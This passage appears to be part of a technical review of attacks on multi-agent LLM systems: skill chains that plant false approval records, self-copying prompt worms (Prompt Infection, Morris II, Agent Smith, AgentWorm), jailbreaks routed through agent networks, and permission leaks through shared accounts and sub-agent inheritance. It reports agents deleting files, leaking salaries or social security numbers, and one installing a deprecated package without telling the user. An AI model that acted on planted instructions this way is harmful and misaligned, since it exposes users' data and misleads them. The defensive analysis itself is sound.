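|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.8% | 15.2% | 13.4% | 12.1% |
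| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 54.3% | 25.4% | 39.9% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 64.1% | 45.6% | 48.2% | 45.8% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 44.3% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 34.5% |

On Nanobot, many chains formed without causing the harm. The widest gap was for data theft with Gemini, where 61.5% of attempts formed a chain and 15.4% completed it. The gap almost disappears on OpenClaw, where at least 90% of the formed chains caused harm, compared with 47% to 71% on Nanobot. Both platforms ran the same four models, so the gap depends heavily on the platform, although Liu and colleagues treat it as a general finding. The published results do not separate late refusals from mistakes, and a developer should not count on the last step to fail.

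Scanner results complicate the claim that each skill is harmless alone. When Liu and colleagues added three other scanners and removed every skill that these flagged, the share of attempts that formed a chain fell from 63.2% to between 31.6% and 40.8%. Part of the original rate evidently came from skills that had passed the marketplace's audit but failed the stricter scans. At least half of that rate remained, so combining skills that pass the scans is still a real problem.

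Dividing the task among more skills helped the attacker only up to a point. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V4 on Nanobot, the average completion rate rose from 35.2% with two skills to 55.4% with three, then fell to 21.8% with six. Liu and colleagues suggest that one middle step makes the handover look routine, while each additional step adds another chance of failure. DecompBench found no consistent relation between the number of steps and success.

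In the study by Dong and colleagues, the attacker writes the skills. One skill leads the agent to record that it has finished useful work and that the user has approved a further action. A later skill tells the agent to act on that record. For example, a user asks for a summary of a file and wants the original kept. The agent writes the summary, records that the original is ready for cleanup, and later deletes the original. The summary may be good, but finishing it did not give the agent permission to delete the file.

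Across six models and four kinds of harmful action, these chains succeeded in 512 of 690 attempts (74%). On GPT-5.4, the success rate was 84.3%. It fell to 17.4% when the researchers put the same instructions into one skill, and to 3.5% when a single skill stated the harmful goal directly.

The comparison with one skill does not isolate the effect of dividing the task, because the merged version also kept the intermediate notes in memory, while the full chain wrote them to a shared file, which may look more official. A third test changed only the record's status from authorised to unauthorised, and the rate on GPT-5.4 fell from 84.3% to 27.0%. The false approval therefore accounted for much of the original rate, although the agent still went ahead in about a quarter of cases after reading that the action was unauthorised.

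Harm can also lie in the total when every part is acceptable. Another of Dong and colleagues' attacks makes the agent record that a piece of work is done and that it should start another. If each round costs b tokens and leads to another with probability p, the expected cost is

b + bp + bp² + … = b / (1 − p)

At p = 0.9, that is ten times what one round uses. In the experiments, average token use rose to between 2 and 36 times its normal level. The highest figure was for Kimi K2.6, which passed the same number of the task's checks as it did without the attack. Anyone inspecting a single round would see an agent doing useful work.

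In both skill studies, a single agent could see the whole job, so the limit on local checks applies to the marketplace scanner but does not explain the agent's behaviour. Dong and colleagues' theorem applies to a reader that has only the record, but the agent they tested also had the user's request and could have compared it with the record.

Telling the agent to make that comparison helped only partly. Dong and colleagues marked files written under a skill as untrusted and told GPT-5.4 to compare them with the original request. The attack's success rate fell from 84.3% to 59.1%. The share of checks passed on ordinary tasks with no attack also fell, from 86.7% to 56.3%. The agent had the information that the theorem requires, but it still let many attacks through and failed many checks on ordinary tasks.

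The problem of the false record also applies to a team of agents. If the office assistant's database agent wrote the record and the mail agent acted on it, the mail agent would not have the original request to compare it with, and the limit would apply in full. Passing the request along with each task, or giving a monitor the entire chain, would remove that obstacle, but the single-agent results suggest that many attacks would still succeed.

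## How injected instructions copy themselves from agent to agent

A hostile line in the supplier's quote gets through the office assistant only if each agent passes it on. The reader may leave it out of its summary, or the orchestrator may reword it so that it no longer works. An attacker can make both less likely by adding an order to repeat the whole text in the agent's output. If the agent complies, the next agent receives the hostile line intact, along with the order to repeat it.

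In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) built an injected prompt that copies itself from agent to agent and tested it on teams of agents running GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their success rates are out of date, but attacks from 2026 still combine a harmful task with an instruction to spread.

### The four parts of Prompt Infection

Lee and Tiwari divide the hostile text into four parts by function. *Prompt hijacking* makes the agent drop its original task. The *payload* assigns new tasks by role, so the same text can give a database agent and a code runner different work. *Data* is a shared note where each agent adds what it has collected. *Self-replication* makes the agent copy the whole text for the next agent.

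An attacker would need three of the office assistant's agents to steal customer records from it. The reader copies the injected text into its report, the database agent adds the records to the note, and the code runner sends the note to the attacker's server. None of them could do this alone, because the reader can't access the database and the database agent has no outside connection. In a scam, the last agent shows the user a malicious link but leaves out the copied instruction, so the user never sees it.

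Lee and Tiwari call the effect *recursive collapse*. A healthy chain of N agents applies a different function at each step, and an infected one applies the same function g every time:

f₁ → f₂ → … → f_N becomes g → g → … → g

This is a more conspicuous attack than the false error message that Triedman and colleagues used, which left every agent doing its normal job.

### What copying added, and what tagging changed

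In the experiments, one agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and agents such as a strategist, an editor and a writer then worked on the result. Lee and Tiwari combined 120 user requests with three attack aims (scams, malware links and manipulated content) and tested data theft separately. For comparison, they used an attack that told the first agent to pass a single order to the next agent, with no further copying.

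When all the agents shared the full message history, the self-copying attack succeeded about 14% more often than the non-copying attack on GPT-4o and about three times as often on GPT-3.5. Data theft was an exception, because copying helped in teams of three, but the non-copying attack did about 8% better on average in larger teams. This may be because copying a long text complicates an already difficult task.

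When agents saw only part of the history, the injected instructions copied themselves successfully about 20% less often, because a single agent that failed to relay them broke the chain. The comparison attack rarely spread past two agents, which was too few to steal data.

The self-copying attack worked better on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5. Among the attacks that failed, GPT-4o ignored 66% and GPT-3.5 ignored only 9%. Lee and Tiwari describe GPT-4o as more resistant because of these figures, but the figures show why attacks failed, not how often. The attack benefits from a competent model because it depends on accurate copying, and GPT-3.5's failures more often came from garbling the copy or botching the task.

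As a defence, Lee and Tiwari propose *LLM tagging*, in which software puts the agent's name in front of each message so that the next agent can tell it did not come from the user. Tagging alone reduced the success rate by only 5%. It did much better in combination:

| Defence used with tagging | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request around agents' messages | 16% |
| An order never to modify the user's instructions | 3% |
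| Marking agents' text with a special symbol | 0% |

The zero success rate may not hold against other attacks. Marking alone also stopped every attack until Lee and Tiwari reformatted the hostile text, after which 76% succeeded. They wrote their attacks by hand and acknowledge that automatically generated ones might get past tagging. A tag also identifies only the last sender, so a report containing the supplier's words would carry the reader's name.

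### The arithmetic of spread

Suppose each agent in a chain relays a working copy with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the instruction survives n handovers is

pⁿ

If each agent independently passes on an injected instruction with probability p, the instruction survives n handovers with probability pⁿ. It survives five handovers 59% of the time when p is 0.9 and 3% of the time when p is 0.5. This formula applies when each agent sees only its predecessor's message. If the agents share a full history, the last one can read the original text even if an agent in the middle ignored it.

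In a network, an infected agent can pass the instruction to several others. If it reaches k agents that are not yet infected, it infects kp of them on average, and after g rounds of this the expected number of new infections is

(kp)ᵍ

Early spread grows if kp is above 1. With k = 3 and p = 0.5, each infected agent produces 1.5 more, so the fifth round brings about 7.6 new infections. With p = 0.3 the figure is 0.9, and the outbreak fades. Even above 1, an outbreak can die early through bad luck. The probability q of that, starting from one agent, is the smallest solution of

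q = (1 − p + pq)ᵏ

which is 24% for k = 3 and p = 0.5.

Real agents that run the same model tend to react alike rather than independently, which can make long chains more dangerous than the formula implies. If agents always copied half of an attacker's texts and never copied the other half, the average p would be 0.5, but half of the texts would survive five handovers instead of the 3% given by the formula. Rewording makes long chains less dangerous, because p falls as the copies get worse. In a network, k also shrinks as more of an agent's contacts become infected.

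A false claim can spread from agent to agent without an instruction to copy it. In Wang and Mannby's tests, aggregator agents repeated a fooled worker agent's error in nearly every run.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a small town in which GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The instruction reached all 10 agents in 4.7 turns and all 50 in about 10.7. They conclude that the instruction spreads more efficiently in larger populations, because the number of turns grew more slowly than the population. Any infection that can double each turn would show the same pattern, since perfect doubling takes four turns to reach 10 agents and only six to reach 50.

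The town's memory system mattered at least as much as its size. Each agent recalled only the three stored memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency, so an agent that would obey the injected instruction did not spread it if the instruction was never retrieved. A language model rated importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the infection text an average of 1.94, and the outbreak ended after three turns. Lee and Tiwari then added text aimed at the rating model, which raised the score to 10 and allowed the infection to take over the town.

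### The email worm

In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built a self-copying attack on email assistants and named it Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the internet in 1988. The attack targeted an assistant that stores all correspondence and answers new mail automatically, using the most relevant stored messages as context.

The assistant stores the attacker's email like any other. Later, someone else writes to the same user, and the assistant retrieves the attacker's email while preparing a reply. The model copies the hostile text into the reply and adds addresses and phone numbers from the other retrieved messages. The recipient's assistant stores that reply and can then spread the text in the same way. Nobody has to click on anything, but the worm spreads only when new mail arrives. Cohen and colleagues also built a version hidden in an image, which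 made the assistant forward it immediately.

They tested the text version on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro with 50 real emails from one researcher's account, varying how many stored messages the assistant retrieved. The chance of spread for each incoming email is

P(hostile email retrieved) × P(text copied and data leaked, once retrieved)

With Gemini Pro, the two factors moved in opposite directions:

| Messages retrieved | Hostile email among them | Copied and leaked | Reported spread |
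|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | Once in 10–20 emails |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | Once in 2–5 emails |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | Once in about 10 emails |

A larger context is more likely to include the hostile email, but the model then copies it less reliably. The spread rate reported for the middle row may be too high. If retrieval rose and copying fell within that row's range as they did across the table, multiplying the two rates gives 16% to 24%, or about one in every four to six emails.

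In the peer-reviewed version, Cohen (2025) reports that each infected client compromised 20 new ones within one to three days. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review, describes the updated tests, which used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages infected a new assistant. At that rate, an infected assistant would have to send about 100 replies to infect 20 others, and every recipient would need an assistant that also stores mail and answers it automatically. Outside a simulation, k would count only people with such assistants.

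The attack worked on 2023 models, and *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reproduced it on Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) used hostile text in an email's subject line to make Google's Gemini assistant leak the subject of another message. The paper describes a worm as a possible extension of that attack but does not test one.

### Agent Smith's million agents

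An attacker can spread instructions through something that agents already exchange unchanged, so that the attack doesn't rely on a model to copy text. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used an image. The simulated agents ran LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts pictures and text, and each kept an album of recent images. In every round, the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and added the image to its own album.

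Gu and colleagues made small changes to an ordinary picture, calculated so that agents would pick it from the album and then produce a chosen harmful sentence. They model the spread much as epidemiologists model a disease. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier passes it on when it asks the question, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round, for instance because newer images push it out of the album. Then

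change in c per round = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The factor 1 − c accounts for partners that already have the image, and the division by two accounts for only half of the agents asking questions in each round. At the start, a carrier infects β/2 others per round and keeps the image for an average of 1/γ rounds, so it infects β/(2γ) others in total. This quantity plays the same role as kp. If β is greater than 2γ, the share of carriers approaches 1 − 2γ/β. Otherwise, the image dies out. Defenders can therefore aim to keep β at or below 2γ, but Gu and colleagues had no practical defence that did so.

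The time an injected instruction takes to spread through a population of agents grows only with the logarithm of the population's size. With perfect transmission and no recovery, spreading through a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than spreading through a million.

In the million-agent simulation, almost all agents produced the harmful sentence before round 32. According to the paper's opening figure, the attack began with one agent, but according to its description of the experiment, the researchers put the image into 1,024 albums to reduce computation. By their formula, starting with one album would have added at least 14 rounds. This affects the speed of the spread more than the conclusion, since one album was enough in the smaller simulations.

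The conditions favoured the attacker, since all the agents ran the same model and met at random, and Gu and colleagues had optimised the image against that model. They also got the attack to work on a population split evenly between LLaVA and another model, but only after optimising the image against both. In one setting with 256 agents, cutting each agent's album from ten images to two reduced the share of agents producing the harmful sentence in round 16 from 78% to 54%.

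When Gu and colleagues allowed only very small changes to the image, it sometimes kept spreading even though the agents stopped producing the harmful sentence. Counting the agents that carry the image would then overstate the harm, and an agent that behaves normally may still be passing the image on.

### How the shape of the network matters

In *Agent Smith*, any agent could meet any other. Real systems restrict which agents can communicate, and *Agents Under Siege* (Khan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) examines how an attacker could exploit the pattern of connections. In this attack, which does not copy itself, the attacker splits a jailbreak into chunks, enters them through one agent and relies on the system's normal forwarding to bring them together at a target agent that outsiders cannot reach directly.

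Each link from agent u to agent v has a capacity F(u,v), the number of tokens it can carry, and a risk G(u,v) that a safety filter on the link catches the text. If f(u,v) is the number of hostile tokens on the link, the attacker wants to send as many as possible to the target while minimising

total risk = sum over all links of G(u,v) × f(u,v)

No link can carry more than its capacity, and every agent along the way must pass on as much as it receives. This is a *minimum-cost maximum-flow* problem, which standard software can solve. Planners solve the same kind of problem to move goods cheaply through a transport network.

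The chunks may arrive in any order, so Khan and colleagues optimised the text to work on average across the possible orders. Five chunks can arrive in 120 orders, and testing all of them at every step takes a lot of computation. A random sample of 64 orders produced a 56% success rate, but a sample of 16 produced only 8%.

On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the average success rate ranged from 41% for a version of Llama 3.1 trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to 81% for Mistral 7B. The same requests never succeeded undisguised. The models have at most 9 billion parameters, most predate 2025, and the attacker knows the target's architecture and part of the network, so these rates are weak evidence about commercial systems.

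The attack succeeded about 78% of the time when every agent was linked to every other and about 60% when the agents formed a chain. More links give the attacker more capacity and more ways around a filter, whereas in a chain the text has to pass every filter between the entry point and the target.

Having fewer links between agents also limits self-copying. In a one-way chain, each agent can pass the instruction to only one other, so k is 1, kp cannot exceed 1, and the number of new infections cannot grow from one step to the next. In a fully connected group of N agents, the first infected agent can reach all N − 1 others.

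The office assistant lies between these extremes. If a file infects the reader, the instruction reaches the orchestrator with probability p, and the orchestrator can then pass it to the other three sub-agents. The expected number of further infections is

p + 3p²

or 1.25 with p = 0.5. All of the spread passes through the orchestrator, so one effective check there would stop it, while an orchestrator that copies reliably would expose every sub-agent.

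### Self-copying attacks on current agent software

By 2026, researchers had moved from simulated towns to software people were using. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active instances, and its agents can meet in group chats and on other messaging platforms. The researchers ran an unmodified version from March 2026 on isolated networks, with five language models, three routes of infection and three harmful tasks. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials.

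An infected agent can send the hostile instruction directly, share a link to it or recommend a marketplace skill that contains it. The model may reword the instruction when sending it directly, whereas a link or skill leads each new agent to the same stored text. Recommending a skill was the most reliable method, with an 82% success rate, and no model consistently resisted it. Infections continued for up to five handovers, and Zhang, Wei and colleagues attribute most of the weakening between handovers to rewording.

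If p were 0.63 in a live network, an infected agent would need to reach 1.6 others on average for the infection to grow, and many group chats contain more agents than that. This is a rough guide, because an agent in a test faces a determined attempt at infection, while one in a busy chat may never process the message.

The agents also do not have to be identical. An adapted version of the attack had similar success rates on Hermes Agent, which other developers built independently. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spreads between different agent programs through files that the agents reread.

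These attacks spread an instruction among agents that are already running. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a separate danger, in which an agent breaks into other computers and installs copies of itself, whether or not those computers already run an agent.

The main experiments with self-copying instructions took place in closed environments. Lee and Tiwari put no hostile prompts into public systems, Cohen and colleagues infected virtual machines on their own laptops, and the OpenClaw tests ran agents on private networks. *Compositional Threat Analysis* classes the email worm as a demonstration of feasibility, not an outbreak on public email. The OpenClaw tests make an outbreak more plausible than the 2024 simulations did, because they used software as people install it. But they do not show whether a self-copying instruction has ever spread through a public network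 of agents.

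## How shared permissions turn a passed message into a data leak or takeover

The harm from a passed message depends on what the last agent in the chain is allowed to do, and that agent often can't tell who started the chain. A self-copying instruction could reach every agent in a company and still do little damage if none of them could send mail, change a record or run a program.

### How the requester disappears

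Suppose a trainee asks the office assistant to email her everyone's salaries, which trainees may not see. She has logged in, so the orchestrator can identify her, but it has no list of who may see what. It sends the database agent a request for the salary table that doesn't mention the trainee. The database agent queries the database through its own account, which may read salaries because the finance director also uses the assistant. The database checks that account's permissions and returns the table, and the mail agent sends it to the trainee from the company's account.

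The trainee's identity is lost at the first handover, because the task is a sentence of plain text and nothing prompted the orchestrator to include her name. The database then applies the agent's permissions instead of hers, so her lack of authority doesn't matter. The database's log shows a routine query from the assistant.

Developers can fix this by making the database agent log in as whoever is using the assistant. The database then refuses the trainee. But a supplier doesn't need to log in at all if planted text reaches the database agent while the finance director is asking a question:

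| Account the database agent uses | Trainee asks for the salaries | Planted text asks during the finance director's session |
|---|---|---|
| One shared account | Allowed | Allowed |
| The current user's account | Refused | Allowed |

When the agent queries the database through the finance director's own account, the database correctly identifies the director but cannot tell that the query came from someone else's text. The agent thus becomes a confused deputy for the supplier.

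Reading the salaries isn't yet a leak. If R(x) is the set of actions that agent x may take, an instruction that gets through agents 1 to n can draw on

R(1) ∪ R(2) ∪ … ∪ R(n)

which is everything that at least one of them may do. The database agent can read salaries but can't contact outsiders, and the mail agent can contact outsiders but can't read salaries. Together they can send the salaries to the supplier. If the mail agent could write only to the finance director, the same chain of messages would deliver the salaries to someone who may see them anyway.

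### Planted text and a privileged user's question

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack on a system that does check the user's rights. An orchestrator directs a database agent and a notification agent, which sends email. The staff database has a public table and a private one that holds social security numbers. When a user without access to the private table asks a question, the database agent can't read that table or learn that it exists, so the attacker gains nothing by jailbreaking the system directly.

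But the attacker can put text into a field of the public table. A junior employee might have permission to edit it, or a company might automatically file a customer's complaint there. The researchers skipped this step and started with the text already in place.

Later, an employee with full access asks something ordinary, such as which department a colleague works in. The database agent reads the planted text along with the answer. It uses the employee's access to fetch the social security numbers, and in its report it instructs the orchestrator to have them sent to the attacker's address. The orchestrator assigns this task to the notification agent, which sends the email.

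Naik and colleagues wrote ten attack texts, each in one version that used the private table's exact structure and one that didn't. They combined these with five ordinary questions and three database sizes and ran every combination ten times, which makes 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a success only if the correct numbers arrived at the attacker's address. They report the expected number of queries for each successful leak:

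queries per leak = total runs / successful runs, rounded up

The ranges below cover the three database sizes.

| Model | Attacker knows the table's structure | Attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no leak | No leak |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leak | No leak |

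GPT-4.1 mini therefore leaked the numbers in between a ninth and a quarter of runs, or slightly more. The paper counts o4-mini as vulnerable, but that model leaked only once in 3,000 runs. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

The paper also concludes that hiding the database's structure offers little protection. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash support this, but with GPT-4.1 the attack took about two to three times as many queries when the attacker didn't know the structure.

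Even an attack that rarely succeeds can expose every employee's number, because the planted text stays in the database and one success leaks them all. At GPT-4.1's rate of one in 42, with the smallest database and no inside knowledge, 50 independent queries give a 70% chance of at least one leak. Naik and colleagues warn that even a rate of one in 500 could leak the data of a 100-person company within five days. That estimate implies 500 queries, one per person per day, and a 63% chance of a leak. It also assumes that everyone has access to the private table and that every query touches the planted text, so a real leak at that rate would probably take longer.

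The attack also lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on ordinary questions, which a user might notice. The model answered between 92% and 100% of them correctly without the attack, but only between 62% and 78% with the text in the database.

### What changed as the system grew

Database size had no consistent effect on the leak rate across versions with five to 100 rows per table. The paper's suggestion that production databases may be just as exposed is plausible, but the experiment tested only far smaller ones.

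Adding agents didn't have a consistent effect either. With a report writer and a calendar agent in the team, each leak from Gemini 2.5 Flash took more than twice as many queries. GPT-4.1 mini hardly changed, and GPT-4.1 became safer with one database and less safe with the other two.

Adding an orchestrator made leaks more frequent with GPT-4.1 but slightly less frequent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. To test this, Naik and colleagues removed the notification agent and changed the attacker's goal to copying the private numbers into the public table. GPT-4.1 leaked once in 167 to 250 queries when the user queried the database agent directly, and once in 42 to 63 when the queries went through an orchestrator.

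Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked as a lone database agent. Under an orchestrator, it leaked once in 78 queries with the smallest database and once in several hundred with the others. It withstood all the attacks only in the email version, although the paper states that it withstood them all. Naik and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have made it wary of suspicious email addresses, but this can't explain why adding an orchestrator mattered when the goal was to copy the numbers in both cases. Perhaps the orchestrator turned the planted instruction into an ordinary task and sent it back to the database agent, much as agents relayed a bare command in the malware experiments by Lupinacci and colleagues.

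The database agent's model was especially important. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents, the email attack succeeded once in 6 to 16 queries. With the roles reversed, it never succeeded in four of the six settings and needed at least 84 queries in the other two. In the first setup, GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the planted order in a way that hid its purpose, which left the stronger orchestrator few warning signs to detect. Wang and Mannby found the same loss of warning signs with forged records, but here the weaker model that read the order also had permission to fetch the private data.

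### Borrowed access in commercial products

The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a product companies use. Azure DevOps is a Microsoft service where teams store code and review each other's proposed changes. Its official MCP server lets an agent act there with all of its user's permissions. Manifold Security found that a contributor can hide a comment in the description of a proposed change. The web page doesn't display the comment, but the server passes it to the reviewer's agent.

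In Manifold's demonstration, the agent started an automated job in a different project, read a confidential page that the contributor couldn't open, and posted its contents where the contributor could read them. The agent had permission for every step. Reviewers are often more senior than the people whose work they check, so the contributor can expect the agent to have wider access than their own.

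This attack needed only one agent, because the reviewer's permissions covered both reading the secret and publishing it. It worked only if the reviewer let the agent run tools without asking. If the agent had asked each time, the reviewer might have wondered why a code review involved a job in an unrelated project. Microsoft already marked text from wiki pages and build logs as untrusted, but the tool that fetches proposed changes lacked this protection. The Hacker News confirmed that the gap was still there on 21 July 2026.

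Tenet Security, another security firm, carried out a similar attack through Sentry, which collects error reports from software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, anyone can submit a report using a key that Sentry's customers publish in their web pages. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix recent errors, Sentry's MCP server returns the attacker's false report in the same format as Sentry's own advice. The agent then runs the attacker's command with the developer's full privileges. Tenet reports an 85% success rate across popular coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Triedman and colleagues used a similar false error message, but here the agent that reads the error can also run the "fix", so no orchestrator has to pass it on.

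### What a new sub-agent inherits

The agents in the database experiments existed before the job began, but many systems create sub-agents during a job, and the software has to determine what each one receives. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examined this in three open-source frameworks: OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero. Researchers had also infected OpenClaw and Hermes with self-copying instructions.

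OpenClaw can create a sub-agent that holds a continuing conversation or one that does a single task and reports back. The conversational kind gets a copy of its parent's entire context, including the chat history and tool settings, and can fall back on the parent's login credentials. OpenClaw also gives sub-agents every tool except four that manage sessions. A sub-agent created only to tell jokes may therefore be able to run programs and edit files.

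| What a sub-agent receives | OpenClaw | Hermes and Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The parent's full context, if the sub-agent is conversational | Instructions for its role and whatever the parent selects |
| Tools | All except four | No enforced limit by role, but fewer openings for misuse |
| Power to shut down other sub-agents | Yes, if the sub-agent is conversational | The attack doesn't apply |

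If m(a) is the parent's memory and the child b receives a full copy, then

m(b) = m(a)

so any planted text in the parent is also in the child. The same step repeats when the child creates sub-agents of its own. One injection into the top agent can therefore reach every conversational sub-agent below it, and the text needs no order to copy itself because the framework does the copying. A sub-agent may still ignore the text, but it will certainly receive it.

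Cai and colleagues tested whether a sub-agent inherits its parent's memory by telling the main agent to read a file whenever a message contained a keyword. They then had it create a sub-agent to tell jokes about history. Nobody gave the sub-agent this rule, but it followed the rule when they used the keyword. The test shows that the sub-agent inherited the rule, but doesn't show any continuing link to the parent's memory. Cai and colleagues call the inheritance "live" because the sub-agent reported text they had since added to the file, but it had only opened the file again.

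In the test of tool permissions, a sub-agent ran a disguised program and set it to start at every login, and OpenClaw did not stop it. In another test, a sub-agent that reported the price of Bitcoin shut down a second sub-agent that was tracking the price. Neither was the other's parent, so the first should not have been able to shut down the second. An attacker could use this weakness to remove an agent that monitors the others.

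The fourth weakness concerns outdated information. The main agent checked a shared file and recorded it as safe, but the record stayed the same when a sub-agent changed the file. This is an old problem with shared files, and it differs somewhat from the danger in the paper's theory, where a parent deletes planted text but a sub-agent keeps the copy it received earlier. That danger seems to follow directly from the copying, but the demonstration doesn't test it.

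Cai and colleagues reproduced the weaknesses with models from five other companies, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2, and conclude that changing the model does not meaningfully improve security. They give no success rates, so their results don't distinguish a model that usually refused from one that always complied. They also turned on command-line access, which the default setup did not include, and gave the harmful orders directly to the sub-agents. The tests therefore show that OpenClaw did not block these actions, but they give much weaker evidence of how often an outsider's text would cause them.

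Hermes and Agent Zero did better mainly because they have fewer features. Neither can create conversational sub-agents, so neither is exposed to the full copying of memory or the shutdown attack. Hermes also asks the user to confirm some dangerous commands. But neither enforces tool limits based on a sub-agent's role, so a future feature could bring the same problems back.

A sub-agent can inherit a harmful setting as well as harmful text. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports a test by the firm Forever Security on Claude Code. A planted instruction file got the assistant to send its model requests through the attacker's server in about half of attempts. Those requests contained the user's login token, which was enough to take over the account. The file was also written to make Claude Code start a helper agent,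 which connected through the attacker's server immediately. In about a fifth of tests, this let the researchers run code during the same session.

### Approvals that cover more than the user meant

A user's permission can also outlast the reason for giving it. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* describes an OX Security test in which a malicious MCP server requested access to a harmless file through Claude Code. The user chose "always allow". The server then requested a file of sensitive settings and got it without the user being asked again.

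The test used Claude Haiku 3.5, a 2024 model, and a newer model might notice the second request. Anthropic replied that "always allow" was working as documented, and that the model's ability to spot malicious content is not a security boundary. On that view, a better model would make the attack less likely, but the permission would remain.

Sometimes a flaw in a tool gives an agent more access than the developer approved. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes such a flaw in an abandoned MCP server that lets agents control a web browser. A prompt injection can make the agent use the server to start any other program, even though the developer approved only web browsing. The maintainers archived the server in May 2025 and don't plan to fix the flaw. Coding agents still install abandoned servers like this one because the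 servers' names appear in the models' training data. In one case, an agent looked up the package, was told it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

Approvals at different stages of an automated job can also combine to leak secrets. Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the companies' own code repositories. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes a sequence in which one stage approves a command because it looks harmless, and a later stage publishes the output by default. Anthropic's system leaked secrets this way. Anthropic fixed each route that Meged reported, and he then found another.

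OpenAI's Codex had a related problem in jobs whose stages share a workspace, because a later stage treated what an earlier one had written as trusted context. Google's tool failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had set. Google's advisory covering this finding has a severity of 10.0, the maximum on the standard scale for software flaws. Meged argues that prompt injection only delivered these attacks and that the real faults were in how the surrounding software combined its decisions about trust.

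### Protocol pivoting

An attack can also move between the protocols that connect agents. *Protocol Pivoting*, a May 2026 preprint, argues that the designers of MCP and A2A each assumed their protocol would operate alone. In *protocol pivoting*, an attacker enters through one protocol, exploits the trust between the two, and reaches something accessible only through the second.

The preprint sets out three scenarios. In the first, an attacker who has entered through MCP uses A2A to gain further privileges, because other agents trust the agent the attacker has misled. In the office assistant, text in a supplier's file could lead the orchestrator to send a request to a shipping company's agent, which accepts it as coming from a regular customer. In the second, a malicious agent poses as a legitimate one over A2A and gains the use of tools connected through MCP. In the third, text that arrives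 through one protocol changes what an agent does through the other.

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, uses the same name for a series of attacks he demonstrated over five months in 2026. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, links the attacks to systems at Google, JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7, Weaviate, the French government's digital service and the US federal government. In the typical attack, one agent passes a hostile instruction to the next as a routine task.

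The most serious flaw with a published severity score, 8 out of 10, was in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases. According to Infobae, an attacker could manipulate one of the tool's parameters to make it send requests to an internal service. The software followed redirects without properly checking where they led, so a request to a permitted address could end up at a private one. Google fixed the flaw by restricting the network addresses the tool can contact. In September, the security company Rapid7 fixed a flaw that scored only 2.7.

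Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. The attack does begin that way, with outside text misleading an agent. But the fault in Google's tool was an ordinary failure to check addresses, and Google fixed it without making any model harder to deceive. The new name is useful if it leads developers to look for such faults in the tools behind an agent. A documented case of an instruction crossing from MCP to A2A or back would better justify the name, but neither news account describes one.

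### What the protocols leave to developers

Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* explains that developers, not MCP, decide how users prove their identity, how a server stores passwords and which privileges it holds over the database behind it. Developers therefore choose whether the server uses a shared account or the user's own.

Akamai, an internet security company, reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and found vulnerabilities in three widely used projects. They included familiar faults such as missing login checks and database commands built from unchecked input. The flaw in the server for the Apache Pinot database had a severity score of 10.0. An attacker who can reach a server with no login check doesn't have to mislead an agent first.

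A major revision of MCP came out on 28 July 2026. In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri credit it with removing several old weaknesses, including some poor authentication methods and a way to hijack sessions. The revision also gives a central role to OAuth, a standard for granting an application limited access to an account. But they warn that the revision leaves developers to build the critical security boundaries. Kale (2026) also regards this as its main consequence in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*. OAuth could help stop the trainee who asks for salaries, because the database could check her own access. It would do little about the supplier's text, because that arrives while an authorised user is logged in.

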